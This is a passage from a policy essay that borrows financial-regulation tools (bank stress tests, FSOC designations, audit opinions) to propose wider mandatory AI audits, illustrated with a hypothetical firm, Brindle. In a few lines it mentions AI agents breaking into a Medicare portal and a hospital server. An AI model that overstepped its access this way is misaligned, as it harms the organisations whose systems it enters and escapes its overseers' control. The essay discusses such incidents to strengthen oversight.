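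The method scores banks by their shares of a total, so if every bank doubled its derivatives, no score would change, although the system might be much more fragile. American regulators partly avoid this problem with a second calculation that compares banks with fixed amounts.

The Financial Stability Board (2021), an international body of regulators, evaluated the "too big to fail" reforms and found that the largest banks had more capital than before the crisis and that the benefits of the reforms outweighed the costs. The score was only one of those reforms, so these results can't be attributed to it alone.

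### Stress tests

In a stress test, a supervisor invents a crisis and calculates whether each bank would survive it. The Federal Reserve's annual scenario typically includes a deep recession, a surge in unemployment and a fall in property prices. The Fed applies the same scenario to all the large banks it tests and runs their data through its own models, so a bank can't pick a crisis that suits it. Banks that do worse must hold more capital. In the first such test, in 2009, regulators found that 10 of the 19 largest American banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital.

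A mandated scenario covers only the dangers its writers chose. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its long-term bonds. It had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, partly because of looser rules for banks of its size. It might have passed anyway, since the main scenarios of those years assumed interest rates would fall.

Most stress tests also examine banks one at a time, as the supervisor did in the bond example. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England instead presented about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms with the same hypothetical market shock and asked what each would do. It worked out how their reactions would combine, then asked them again. The combined reactions made the shock worse, especially in the corporate bond market. This exercise was much closer to a test of the whole system, but the answers were hypothetical,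 and fund managers may act differently when they are frightened.

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Outsiders may well find mistakes in the models, but a bank that knows the scenario and the model in detail can also arrange its assets to do well on the test without becoming safer. Averaging makes the capital requirement steadier but slower to react. If a bank's projected loss rises from 2 to 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the average is only 3 percent in the year of the increase.

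Ordinary supervision is also narrowing. In August 2026, two other American bank regulators told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

### Designating firms that are not banks

In 2008 the US government had to rescue the insurer American International Group (AIG) because one of its units had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage securities for banks. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, while a federal agency that specialized in savings banks was responsible for the whole group and did not grasp the danger in time.

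In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury secretary. Under section 113, the Council can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. The decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's. This power allows regulators to widen their own scope when a danger appears outside it.

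The Council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. MetLife sued, and a federal judge canceled its designation in March 2016. The Council had assumed MetLife was in distress and examined what would follow. The judge held that the Council's own guidance required it to assess how likely distress was, and that it should also have considered what designation would cost the company.

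The judge's view has some merit, because supervising a company that is almost certain never to fail costs a lot and prevents little. But the chance that a large insurer will collapse is very hard to estimate, and regulators before 2008 would probably have put AIG's close to zero. The score for global banks avoids this problem by leaving out the likelihood of failure.

The government dropped its appeal after a change of administration, and the Council released the other three companies, as described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). No company is still designated under section 113. GE Capital's release is the best evidence that the power had some effect, because the company first shed more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing. But General Electric also had commercial reasons to shrink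 the business, and the loans it sold went to other lenders.

Since then, the Council's guidance has changed with the party in power. In 2019, the Council promised to weigh costs against benefits and to address risky activities across the industry before singling out a company. It dropped both promises in 2023 and proposed restoring them in March 2026 in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A "threat" would again have to be capable of inflicting "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", whereas the 2023 guidance required only substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity. The Council would also consider whether regulation endangers stability by slowing economic growth.

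Rules for an activity have an advantage over rules for a company because they cover every firm that does it and don't just push business from one firm to another. But the Council mostly has to ask other agencies to write these rules, and an agency may refuse or lack the power.

The proposal was still not final in mid-July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), an account of the September 29 meeting, lists no vote on it.

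The power has gone unused for years in any case. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of government inspectors, found that the Council's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council said that it had no company to consider and that other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors accepted this and suggested changing the charter.

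The inspectors also narrowed their own audit. They had planned to assess whether the 2023 guidance was good enough to deal with threats, but they gave no conclusion because the Council had since proposed to replace it. EY had similarly given no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment during the European Commission's investigation.

### Smaller on the reporting date

The score for global banks long relied mostly on year-end figures, so a bank could lower it by shrinking for a few days in December. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that European banks with the most to gain reduced their activity at year-end. Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, found that American banks mainly cut their derivatives in the fourth quarter.

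The amounts can be large enough to disturb markets. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) found that foreign banks, mostly European, withdrew an average of $170 billion from one American market for short-term loans at the end of each quarter, more than twice what the market lost during the turmoil of 2008. Many European banks reported their ratio of capital to total assets on a single day, whereas American banks had to use daily averages, which gave them much less reason to withdraw.

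Averaging is therefore a fairly simple remedy, and the Basel Committee proposed it for the global score in 2024. It makes more work for banks, which must collect the same figures many times a year.

### Business that moves outside the boundary

A bank can also get rid of an activity permanently, or lose it to a competitor with lighter rules. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that nonbank lenders' share of American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The paper attributed about 60 percent of that growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30 percent to better technology. These figures depend on the paper's model, so they are only rough estimates.

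Stress tests have had a milder effect of the same kind. Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small businesses in risky areas, but total lending did not fall because smaller banks took over some of the customers. Whether this shift means the tests were avoided or worked depends on what happens to the loans. A small bank that fails because of bad loans does far less damage than a giant one, unless hundreds of small banks have made the same kind of loan.

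Risk that regulation pushes out of banks sometimes returns to them. In 2013, American regulators told banks to be more careful about lending to companies that were already deep in debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the largest and most closely supervised banks cut this lending, while lenders outside the regulators' reach made more of these loans. Those lenders also borrowed more from banks, so the banks could still lose money indirectly if the indebted companies failed.

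## Applying these rules to AI audits

Legislators could adapt at least five of the environmental and financial rules to AI, though none were written for it. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). These audits will do much less good if companies can still choose what the audits cover.

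| Existing rule | AI version |
|---|---|
| ISO 14001's guidance against leaving out significant activities | A company must include every AI product or internal use that significantly harms outsiders, or could do so |
| The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's emissions categories | A company must report on every category in a public list of effects on outsiders, or mark it "not assessed" and explain why |
| The control test for company accounts | A company must include a model that reaches people through another business if it can change the model's behavior and gains from its use |
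| The auditor's duty to qualify an opinion | An auditor must state in the opinion which required evidence was missing, and give no opinion if the gap is too large |
| Supervision of the financial system | A public body must collect the same figures from every company and assess their combined effect |

### A ban on leaving out significant harms

Under ISO 14001, a company sets its scope first and then looks for significant impacts inside it. An AI rule should reverse the order. The company would list all its models, products and internal uses, roughly estimate how much each could harm outsiders, and then set the scope. It would need user numbers, complaints from non-users, and logs of what its agents did online.

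Certifiers could enforce this if ISO put it in the binding text of ISO/IEC 42001. But the client chooses and pays the certifier, so a regulator with the power to reject a scope would probably enforce it better.

Deciding which harms are significant is harder. A laboratory can measure a paint factory's solvent in kilograms, but fake nudes, lost jobs and false police tips have no common unit. A regulator could set a separate threshold for each, such as 1,000 fake nudes of real people a year, but companies would then have a reason to split their products. The owner of an image generator that makes 2,400 fake nudes a year could relaunch it as three apps that make 800 each. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up the harms from all products that share an owner or a model, much as the European Court of Justice looked at the whole Spanish railway.

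Thresholds also work badly for rare accidents. A count of past break-ins might have been zero on the day before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. For harms like this, the rule could name a risky activity, such as running agents with access to the open internet, and include it in the audit regardless of how many past incidents it has caused.

### A fixed list of effects on outsiders

The list might cover people shown in generated images, people a model scores, organizations whose computers an agent reaches, jobs, electricity and water, and public information. A regulator or standards body would maintain it, and anyone could spot an empty category.

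A list would also counteract two habits that Raji and colleagues describe. Companies that make policing software naturally put the police who use it ahead of the communities it affects, and internal auditors sometimes favor what is easy to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked.

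Because the emissions categories all use tonnes, researchers could estimate how much 56 technology companies had left out. Each AI category would need its own measure, such as fake nudes per million images or peak megawatts, and nobody could add these measures together. Readers could compare two image generators but not an image generator with a hiring tool. That loss is tolerable because a regulator mostly needs to compare similar products.

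Companies may also learn to satisfy the measure without reducing the harm. Brundage and colleagues consider this problem, known as Goodhart's law, a central risk for AI audits. For example, if the regulator counts nudity, a developer can train its generator to put women in see-through dresses instead, which leaves them hardly better off.

Any list also reflects the priorities of the people who write it. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that supposedly objective risks result from human choices about what to name, measure and address. A list written in 2022 might well have omitted AI agents that break into government servers. An "other" category, like the one in Europe's sustainability standards, would help, but only if companies looked for harms to put in it.

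The category for public information raises a further problem because it concerns speech. A government that requires reports on "misinformation" must decide what is false, and it could use that power against its critics. American courts might also reject the requirement, as an appeals court provisionally did with California's Scope 3 reports. Counting only false answers to questions with an official answer, such as the date of an election, would be safer, but it would leave out nearly all political persuasion.

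### Models supplied through other companies

Suppose Brindle licenses its image model to an invented dating app, Amora, which switches off the nudity filter. Brindle can retrain the model or cancel the license, and it earns a fee for every picture.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits only for companies that develop the most advanced models or significantly extend them. They reason that developers control a model's basic behavior, and that an audit of a company like Amora would not be fully credible unless somebody had also audited the model. But an audit of Brindle alone could miss what Amora did with the filter.

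The financial control test normally assigns an entity to one parent, so that two companies don't both consolidate the same debt. In AI, companies often share control of a model, and assigning it to only one would excuse the other. Letting both include the model, as in Scope 3, would be better. Brindle would report how the model behaves without the filter, and Amora would report how many fake nudes its users made. Brindle might not be able to see Amora's records, so a regulator would have to require Amora to share totals or undergo its own audit.

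A control test fails if the developer gives up control. Once Brindle publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't change or withdraw the copies. The test would then exclude the version that is hardest to control, and a developer could escape an audit by giving its model away. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat publication as an activity and require an audit beforehand.

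### When an auditor must qualify the opinion

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar rule, under which audit reports would list the risks and information excluded and explain why, for example because the company had refused access. If the company had no good reason to refuse, the auditor should draw an "adverse inference", which means counting the refusal against the company. The American accounting rule is a little milder, because when a client significantly restricts an auditor, the auditor ordinarily gives no opinion.

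The rule needs little data beyond a record of what the auditor requested and did not receive. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB, which regulates American company auditors, that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who ignore such standards.

But an auditor can report evidence as missing only if it falls within the agreed or required scope. If Brindle hires someone to examine only its office assistant and hands over every relevant document, the auditor can give a clean opinion and never mention the image generator. The duty to qualify an opinion therefore needs to be paired with a mandated scope.

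A financial audit also covers a period that has ended, whereas an AI company can change its product the day after the audit. Suppose Brindle Pictures' image generator makes 200,000 images a day, and one in 10,000 is a fake nude of a real person, or 20 a day. After the audit, Brindle relaxes a filter, and the rate rises to one in 1,000, or 200 a day. If the auditor returns after 90 days, the generator will have made about 18,000 fake nudes instead of 1,800.

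Desai describes a new service, already on offer, that combines quarterly retesting of AI agents with a SOC 2 examination. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a certificate lapse or go under review whenever the system changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

### Adding up the whole sector

To look for harm from shared hiring models, a public body could run the same 1,000 résumés from qualified applicants through the ten most popular hiring tools. At the error rate used earlier, ten independent tools would almost never all reject the same résumé. If all ten rejected the same 60, that would be a problem no audit of a single tool could reveal. The public body would need legal power to access every tool.

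In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced AI models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The discussions followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that month that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on such a regulator, and that its success would depend on its design.

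The regulator would have to decide whether to examine models together. Testing each model separately before release would repeat the weakness of most bank stress tests and miss harms that appear only after millions of people use the models.

The comparison with banks is weakest for remedies. A supervisor can make a dangerous bank hold more capital. An AI regulator could make companies set aside money for victims, but when several companies help cause the same harm, it would be hard to decide how much each should contribute. There is also no obvious way to compensate programmers who find fewer public answers on Stack Overflow.

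Such a body would also be open to political pressure, especially if it studied how chatbots affect voters. To make capture less likely, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members of their proposed oversight body and including many people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

### Existing proposals

Most current proposals would change the auditor much more than the scope of the audit. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, is the clearest example. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that this could make auditors considerably more honest. But an independent auditor could still be given a narrow assignment, because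 the plan deals with how auditors are chosen and paid.

Other proposals would license independent verification organizations to certify models against claims or requirements. This would change the scope of an audit only if someone other than the company wrote the requirements. In a version that Brundage and colleagues mention, the government would set a maximum level of risk in certain areas, and private organizations would find efficient ways to stay below it. Audits would have to cover those areas, but companies could still choose whether to include harms in other areas.

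Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, the third of which widens the scope. At that level, all of a company's activities are presumed to be in scope, and the auditor may examine anything of concern. Their list of misuse explicitly includes fake nudes, but slow changes to society are out of scope at every level.

Brundage and colleagues favor publishing a list of what an audit leaves out, as does Desai. These lists would not change the auditor or the scope, but they would make omissions easier to criticize.

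The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) addresses scope more directly. In September 2026, it described eight factors that it considers necessary for outside assessment to work. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people", and cites New York City's hiring law as an example of one whose scope is too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT is advising policymakers on both scope and auditors, and its advice would bind companies only if it became law.

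The industry's own proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to a CDT paper summarized in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. This would give evaluators better access, but would not by itself extend their work to effects on rejected job applicants. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes some outside assessors as extra capacity for a developer's own testing, which leaves the developer in charge of the scope.

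### Objections to wider audits

Wider audits could be too expensive for small companies. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. If Brindle's 300 business customers each pay $20,000 a year, its revenue is $6 million, and a lowest-level audit would cost 5 to 10 percent of that. The same audit would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue less than 0.01 percent. CDT warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because their smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

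An exemption for companies with low revenue would spare small companies the cost of an audit, but it would also exempt Brindle's free image generator, which has five million users. An exemption based on how many outsiders a product could affect would make more sense. A small company with a risky product would still face a large bill, as a small chemical plant does.

Wider audits could also become shallow. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental, social and governance record, which can cover anything from global warming to executive pay and risk becoming "cheap talk". One solution is to require a figure for every category but a thorough audit of only a few. If there were twelve categories and a regulator chose three at random each year, the company could not safely neglect any of them. A particular category would still have a 32 percent chance of going four years without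 a thorough audit, so the regulator might choose the most worrying ones more often.

Auditors may resist a broad scope. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reports a commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question if auditors could be liable for false assurance. An auditor can say whether a filter was on, but can hardly give a yes-or-no answer about whether a chatbot damaged public debate.

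Weak measures can also provide false assurance. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups", citing a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues object that this did not address the legal and ethical problems with how Clearview had obtained images of people's faces. More accurate recognition would not help someone whose photograph was in the database without her consent.

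A more basic objection is that companies may ignore what auditors find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers had taken up 40 of a broader group of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator, so the true response rate is probably higher. Still, unless companies also have to respond, adding more harms to an audit may only produce more findings that nobody acts on.

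For some harms, other tools would work better than audits. If a law bans apps that make fake nudes and lets victims sue, victims don't have to wait for an auditor to measure the problem. A grid operator doesn't need to study a company's AI to refuse to connect its data center. But a rejected applicant often can't sue because she doesn't know why the software rejected her, and a hospital may not know that an AI agent entered its server. Audits are most useful for harms like these, where the company has evidence that the victim lacks.

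Liability and audits can also undermine each other. Some people have proposed protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit would make almost everyone worse off. For example, a woman depicted in a fake nude could lose her right to sue the developer because it had passed an audit that didn't cover images.

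### Brindle's new scope

Brindle's first certificate covered only its office assistant, Brindle Desk. Suppose all five rules now apply. Brindle Pictures makes about 7,300 fake nudes a year, well above the threshold of 1,000, so Brindle can't leave it out. The auditor's opinion for 2027 might read:

> This audit covers every AI system that Brindle developed, supplied or used in 2027, including Brindle Desk, Brindle Pictures, the image model it licenses to Amora, its experimental agents and its hiring software. It covers every category in the public list of effects on outsiders. Except for the possible effects of Amora's records, which we could not obtain, Brindle's figures are materially accurate. We give no opinion on whether Brindle's images reduced public trust in photographs.

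The new scope includes all five harms that the first one left out, at least in part:

| Harm | What enters the audit | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate | The rate of fake nudes, and how Brindle handles complaints from people in the pictures | Fakes made through Amora, and copies that spread elsewhere |
| Fake photographs make voters doubt real ones | The number of realistic images of politicians | Whether voters' trust changed, and how much Brindle contributed |
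| An experimental agent breaks into a hospital's server | The agents' permissions and activity logs | A break-in that the logs did not record |
| Brindle's hiring software rejects good applicants | Rejection rates, the cutoff score and the name of the model | Why the vendor's model gave low scores |
| Image generation strains the power grid | Peak electricity use for both products | Whether the grid can supply everyone, which depends on other users |

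The public body could fill some of these gaps. It could add Brindle's electricity use to that of other companies, or test whether the hiring model rejects the same people elsewhere. It would have much more trouble establishing what made voters distrust a photograph.

The figure for fake nudes would be an estimate, because nobody could look at all 73 million pictures the generator makes in a year. A random sample of one million would contain about 100 fake nudes at the rate assumed earlier. Chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 16 to 24 a day, and the software that searched the sample would also make some mistakes. An auditor could still tell whether the rate had doubled since the previous year.

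A parent could now find out roughly how many fake nudes Brindle Pictures makes and compare that number with the figures for other generators. If one of the pictures showed her daughter, she would still need the complaint channel, the police or a court to get it taken down.
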